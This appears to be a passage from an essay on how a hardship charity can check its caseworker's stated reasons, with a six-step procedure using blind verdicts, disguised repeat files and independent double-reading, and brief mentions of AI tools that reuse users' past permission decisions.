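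Some comparisons will not produce a ranking. If Chang is right that two hardships can be on a par, the caseworker may be unable to rank the lost flat against the father's deathbed, however long she considers them. This is useful for the trustees to learn, because they then know where they have to choose for themselves.

AI systems already reuse people's earlier decisions. Yan describes a system by Wu and colleagues (2026) that learns from a user's past choices to predict which data they will let an agent see. Another system, Conleash, reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set limits on how the agent uses it. A third, Janus, can turn one decision into a broader rule, but in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one. The charity faces the same difficulty when it decides what the man's grant implies for the woman who wants to see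 her sister.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who use language models to score large numbers of texts. Attune compares texts with the same score to find what they share, and texts with different scores to find what separates them. The result is still a set of written rules, which have to account for every text and grow more complicated as the texts become more varied. At a hardship fund, where the unusual files are the ones that matter, the rules could soon become unwieldy, but the caseworker could go on using the comparisons even after giving up on the rules.

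### A procedure for the charity

These findings suggest a way to question the caseworker that makes some use of her reasons without relying on them. No study has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. She records a verdict before she writes a reason or sees the system's proposal. | Indirect. Students who analysed their reasons first made different and sometimes worse choices, but nobody in these studies tested officials this way. |
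| 2. On doubtful files, she compares the applicant with a few agreed borderline cases. | Plausible only. |
| 3. She writes down what she thinks decided it, and the charity tests this on other files. | Good evidence that such reasons are often wrong. That testing them improves decisions is only plausible. |
| 4. Old files return to her pile in disguise. | The kidney studies measured noise this way. It doesn't reduce noise. |
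| 5. A colleague judges the file separately, and a third person decides if they differ. | Follows from arithmetic if their errors are independent, which they may not be. |
| 6. The caseworkers discuss their differences and write guidance where they can. | A randomised trial with food inspectors, which combined discussion with training and written standards. |

The third step is to treat a reason as a hypothesis and test it. The studies of choice blindness found that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, so the caseworker's explanation needs a check. Suppose she says she pays people who face a loss that money can't later undo. Someone who hasn't seen her verdicts goes through 100 old files and finds such a loss in 30. She paid 24 of those 30 and 16 of the other 70. Her stated reason predicts 78 of her 100 verdicts correctly (24 grants and 54 refusals), compared with 60 for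 a rule that refuses everyone.

The charity then repeats the exercise on 100 files she hadn't seen when she came up with the reason. If the score falls to 62, she probably fitted the reason to the files in front of her. If it stays near 78, the reason identifies either what she responds to or a fact that tends to accompany it. The charity can find out which by varying that fact, as it did with the fluency of the letters.

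The disguised repeats show how high the score could possibly go. If *a* is the proportion of repeated files on which she gives the same verdict both times, and she is equally steady on all of them, then the proportion of the time she gives her settled answer is:

*s* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

If she repeats herself on 74.5 per cent of files, *s* is 85 per cent. Even a rule that captured her settled view perfectly would match only about 85 of her 100 recorded verdicts, so 78 is better than it looks. With 100 repeated files, the true value of *s* could be anywhere from about 78 to 91 per cent.

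The fifth step costs less than a full panel. If two caseworkers are each right 85 per cent of the time and judge independently, they are right on 97 per cent of the files where they agree. A third person has to read only the remaining quarter. The final decisions are as accurate as a majority vote of three, but the charity pays for about 2.3 readings per file instead of three. To keep the verdicts independent, the charity should delay discussion until all the verdicts are in.

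A stated reason that passes these tests can go into the charity's guidance, and the system can use it to decide some files without a caseworker. The caseworker should still decide the rest, because selecting by stated criteria tends to lose whatever those criteria leave out. If a reason fails the tests, the charity shouldn't present it in a refusal letter as the explanation for the decision, even where it has a duty to give a reason. The caseworker can still tell the applicant which facts she considered and describe the most similar borderline case, without names. He can then argue that his situation is worse than that one, which is easier than arguing about whether it is "exceptional".
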